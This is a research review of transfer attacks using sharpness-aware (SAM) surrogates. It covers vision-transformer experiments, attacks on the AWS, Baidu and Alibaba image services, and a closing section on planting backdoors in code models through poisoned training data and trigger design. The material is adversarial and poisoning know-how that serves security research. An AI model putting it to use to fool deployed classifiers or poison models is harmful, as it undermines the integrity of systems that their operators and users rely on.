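The BMAT paper's baselines include RAP, momentum, input diversity and several methods that adapt or combine surrogates, but the paper doesn't describe any surrogate as trained with SAM. It is hard to predict whether BMAT would help a SAM surrogate. Further training can undo some of SAM's benefit, as it does in LGV with SGD, but BMAT takes only a few steps at a time before restoring the original weights.

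## Tests on transformers, commercial services and other tasks

Almost all the attacks described so far used convolutional surrogates and targets that the researchers could run themselves. Zhang and colleagues also tested transformer surrogates and attacked commercial image classifiers. *Transferable Backdoor Attacks for Code Models via Sharpness-Aware Adversarial Perturbation* (Chang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used SAM-trained surrogates for backdoor attacks on models of program code. SAM surrogates did better than ordinary ones in all three settings, but the gain ranged from a few points to more than 30, and the largest gains can't be attributed to SAM alone.

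### Vision transformers as surrogates

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and processes them as a sequence. Earlier studies found that transformers make worse surrogates than convolutional networks, and one proposed explanation is that existing attacks are too weak to exploit them fully. Zhang and colleagues instead suspect that the cause is how transformers are usually trained. Transformers generally need pretraining on a very large dataset and then fine-tuning with strong data augmentation, which can make a surrogate's gradients less similar to the target's.

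They compared the standard releases of two ImageNet transformers, ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32, with versions trained using SAM. (16 and 32 are the patch widths in pixels.) All four models came ready-made from a public library. The table gives untargeted transfer rates for PGD at a budget of 16/255.

| Target | B/16, standard (%) | B/16, SAM (%) | B/32, standard (%) | B/32, SAM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
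| ResNet-101 | 23.8 | 48.4 | 19.6 | 34.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 37.6 | 69.9 | 35.7 | 55.8 |
| VGG16 | 50.0 | 75.2 | 50.0 | 68.9 |
| Inception v3 | 45.9 | 70.2 | 49.1 | 64.3 |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained | 48.6 | 59.5 | 51.9 | 63.1 |
| Inception-ResNet, adversarially trained | 27.6 | 40.5 | 29.7 | 43.9 |

The SAM versions transfer better in all 12 comparisons, by 11 to 32 points. They are also less accurate (80.2% versus 84.5% for B/16, and 73.7% versus 80.7% for B/32), so better accuracy can't explain the gain.

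The models also differ in ways other than SAM, however. The standard versions were pretrained on a large dataset and fine-tuned on ImageNet with Mixup and RandAugment, which applies random image transformations. The SAM versions were trained from scratch on ImageNet alone. They probably come from Chen, Hsieh and Gong, who released models of this kind with their 2021 paper *When Vision Transformers Outperform ResNets without Pre-training or Strong Data Augmentations*. The paper aimed to improve accuracy, not transfer. It found that transformers converge to extremely sharp minima, and that transformers at flatter minima can outperform ResNets of similar size without the extra data or augmentation.

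If Zhang and colleagues are right about augmentation, dropping it should improve a transformer surrogate even without SAM. The effect could be large. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, heavy Mixup lowered the transfer rate against a ResNet-50 by 36 points, more than any difference in the table. The results are stronger evidence that the standard recipe produces poor surrogates than that SAM produces good ones, because the comparison doesn't include a transformer trained from scratch without SAM or augmentation, which would separate the two effects.

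A stronger attack also closed much of the gap. Adding input diversity and momentum raised the standard B/16's average over the six targets from 38.9% to 66.9%, above the SAM version's 60.6% with plain PGD. The standard B/32 with the stronger attack also beat its SAM version with plain PGD, and both models did so on every target. Weak attacks thus seem to be part of the reason transformers have done poorly as surrogates.

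The SAM version of B/16 gained as much from the stronger attack as the standard one did, reaching 88.0%. For B/32, SAM's average lead shrank from 16 points to 7, and the lead almost disappeared against ResNet-101 (48.9% against 48.4%) and Inception v3 (82.5% against 81.6%).

All six targets are convolutional networks. Convolutional SAM surrogates transfer weakly to transformers, and these experiments don't test whether a SAM-trained transformer would do better. The evidence for adversarial training covers more architectures. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) studied 36 convolutional and transformer models and found that adversarially trained surrogates consistently produced more transferable images.

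### How to score an attack on a commercial service

Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) warn in *Transfer Attacks Revisited* that laboratory findings may not hold for the image classifiers that companies sell as online services. The attacker doesn't have such a classifier's training data, which may be far larger and noisier than ImageNet. The service also returns several labels from its own vocabulary, each with a confidence score. For a photograph of a baseball, it might return "sports", "sphere" and "baseball", in that order, and it is unclear whether that counts as correct.

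They attacked Google Cloud Vision, AWS Rekognition, Baidu and Alibaba with 180 combinations of surrogate and attack, using 200 photographs from ten ImageNet classes. They scored the answers as follows:

1. For each class, they inspected the labels that the service gave to unaltered photographs and picked out by hand those that fit the class.
2. They ignored labels below a confidence threshold, which was 50% for AWS and Google and 10% for Baidu and Alibaba, whose scores tend to be lower.
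3. They counted an untargeted attack as successful if none of the remaining labels fit the original class, and a targeted attack as successful if any of them fit the attacker's class.

A service can return labels for both the original class and the attacker's class, so a targeted attack can succeed without removing the original label. This may explain an odd result in Zhang and colleagues' later tests on AWS, where an ordinary surrogate had a higher success rate in targeted attacks (23.8%) than in untargeted ones (13.4%). The scoring also counts every image sent, so some untargeted successes may come from photographs that the service would have mislabelled anyway.

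### Results on AWS, Baidu and Alibaba

Zhang and colleagues used the same code to send adversarial images from their ImageNette surrogates to three of the services. The table gives the untargeted rates at 16/255. Slight adversarial training here means a Euclidean limit of 1.

| Surrogate training | AWS (%) | Baidu (%) | Alibaba (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 13.4 | 53.8 | 52.2 |
| Cutout | 13.0 | 48.4 | 51.8 |
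| Mixup | 10.8 | 39.6 | 33.8 |
| CutMix | 10.8 | 35.0 | 29.2 |
| SAM | 16.4 | 59.2 | 68.2 |
| Slight adversarial training | 24.0 | 60.4 | 82.6 |
| IR | 23.6 | 60.0 | 86.0 |
| JR | 22.6 | 60.6 | 79.6 |
| SAM and JR | 16.2 | 61.2 | 79.0 |
| SAM and IR | 28.4 | 63.8 | 93.4 |

SAM beat ordinary training on all three services, by 16 points on Alibaba, 5 on Baidu and 3 on AWS. The laboratory experiments didn't show whether SAM helps an attacker who lacks the target's training data. The gain on Alibaba suggests that it does, but not conclusively, because ImageNet is public and the companies may have trained on it too.

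The three-point gain on AWS is too small to rely on. Every rate in the results is a multiple of 0.2 points, which suggests each is based on 500 images. The gain would then be 15 images, which could easily be due to chance. With random noise, Mao and colleagues reached 16.5% on AWS, about the same as the SAM surrogate. They changed every pixel value by a tenth of its range, up or down at random, and redrew the noise until it fooled a surrogate or they had tried 1,000 times. Their changes were about 1.6 times as large as 16/255 and their photographs were different, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, it is unclear how much SAM's gradients contributed on AWS. On Alibaba, the noise reached only 25.4%, far below the SAM surrogate.

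SAM alone was not the best method on any service. Slight adversarial training, IR and JR all did better, in line with the laboratory results on ImageNette. The SAM surrogates had the same small radius of 0.2 in both sets of tests, so the effect of a larger radius is unknown in both.

Combining SAM with IR gave the highest rate on every service. At a budget of 8/255, the combination reached 54.2% on Baidu, against 30.0% for ordinary training, and 55.8% on Alibaba, against 18.6%. On AWS, no surrogate exceeded 11.4% at that budget. Targeted attacks remained difficult. At 16/255 on Alibaba, the targeted rate was 6.4% with ordinary training, 9.8% with SAM and 18.0% with SAM and IR.

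These figures describe the services in 2023, and a company can replace its classifier at any time. Earlier tests by Mao and colleagues gave a different result for Alibaba. They found it about as hard to fool as AWS, with untargeted success rates of 6.4% for Alibaba and 7.1% for AWS, averaged over all their ResNet surrogates and attacks. They caution against ranking services by such numbers, which depend on the chosen classes and the hand-made list of labels.

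### Whether surrogate training matters outside the laboratory

Mao and colleagues concluded that neither adversarial training nor data augmentation had a strong effect on attacks against commercial services. In their regressions, adversarial training raised the untargeted rate by about 1 point and augmentation by less than half a point. Training choices also interacted differently from task to task, and they concluded that finding a good surrogate takes trial and error. If so, laboratory comparisons of SAM with other training methods would be of little use to a real attacker.

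Zhang and colleagues say their results contradict this. Mixup and CutMix lowered the untargeted rate on every service, and slight adversarial training raised it.

The two studies disagree less than this suggests, because they tested different things. The earlier study augmented its data with flips, rotations, colour changes and similar operations, which keep the label unchanged, whereas Mixup and CutMix alter it. Cutout, which also keeps the label, made almost no difference on AWS or Alibaba, much as one would expect from the earlier study. That study also tested only one form of adversarial training, so it could not have detected a benefit that appears at small strengths and fades at larger ones.

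The design of the earlier study also limited how much the surrogate could affect the results. The researchers averaged over nine attacks, several of which transfer badly because they search for the smallest change that fools the surrogate. For the pretrained surrogates in the object classification task, they trained only the last layer, so adversarial images and augmentation could not alter the features from earlier layers. Training only the last layer can't fully explain the small effects, since they were also small for surrogates trained from scratch.

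The later tests give good reason to think that surrogate training matters for attacks on real services, at least for strong attacks with a fixed budget. But they don't show that an attacker can predict the best method. An attacker who preferred SAM to IR and JR because of the CIFAR-10 results would have made the wrong choice on all three services.

Mao and colleagues also found that single-step attacks did better than iterative ones on the services, with an untargeted rate about 7 points higher for the fast method than for PGD. They suggest that the gradient at the original image transfers best, and that attacks which use more information from the surrogate become too specific to it. SAM surrogates seem to have fewer peculiarities, so they might have less of this problem, but the later tests on the services used only PGD and so can't settle the question.

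### Vision-language and code models

No published attack on vision-language models, which process images together with text, appears to use a SAM-trained surrogate. Attacks on these models also have the problem of fitting the surrogate too closely, which *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) tries to address.

Chang and colleagues used a SAM-trained surrogate in a backdoor attack on models that process program code. The attacker tampers with the target's training data so that the finished model behaves normally unless its input contains a trigger, which makes it produce an output the attacker chose. The researchers use the surrogate to design triggers that are hard to detect. The attacker usually has different data from the target's developer, and triggers designed on one dataset often work less well on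 a model trained on another. They used SAM in the hope of finding triggers that depend less on the dataset.

They tested the attack on two tasks, predicting function names and summarizing code, using three Python datasets. The next table shows how often the trigger worked against PLBART, a pretrained code model, with and without SAM. Each figure is an average over surrogates trained on the three datasets.

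| Task and target's dataset | With SAM (%) | Without SAM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Naming, Py150 | 76.9 | 72.2 |
| Naming, CodeSearchNet | 94.6 | 91.1 |
| Naming, PyT | 79.4 | 77.8 |
| Summarizing, Py150 | 79.7 | 74.1 |
| Summarizing, CodeSearchNet | 96.6 | 94.2 |
| Summarizing, PyT | 83.7 | 79.9 |

Removing SAM lowered the attack's success rate by 1.6 to 5.5 points and roughly tripled the spread of the results. The drop was similar, at 2.0 to 6.3 points, after a defence had tried to filter out the poisoned examples. SAM accounts for about two thirds of the full method's average lead over the best earlier attack of this kind. Most of the rest presumably comes from a better search for triggers.

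These averages include cases where the surrogate and target used the same dataset, so they don't show whether SAM helps more when the datasets differ, which was the reason for using it. Chang and colleagues attribute the gain to flat regions of the loss, but they measured the triggers' success and detectability, not the surrogates' sharpness.

The best radius was also small, at 0.02, which is less than half of SAM's usual default. Larger values did worse, the opposite of the result for images, although the test covered only one target model and one task. The surrogate is a small transformer whose weights have a different scale, so its radius of 0.02 can't be compared directly with 0.4 in a ResNet.

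The attack itself may also work better with a smaller radius. A backdoor works only if the target learns to associate the trigger with the attacker's output. Chang and colleagues suggest that a large radius makes the triggers too varied for the target to learn a consistent association. Such variety does no harm in an image attack, where the target never trains on the adversarial images.
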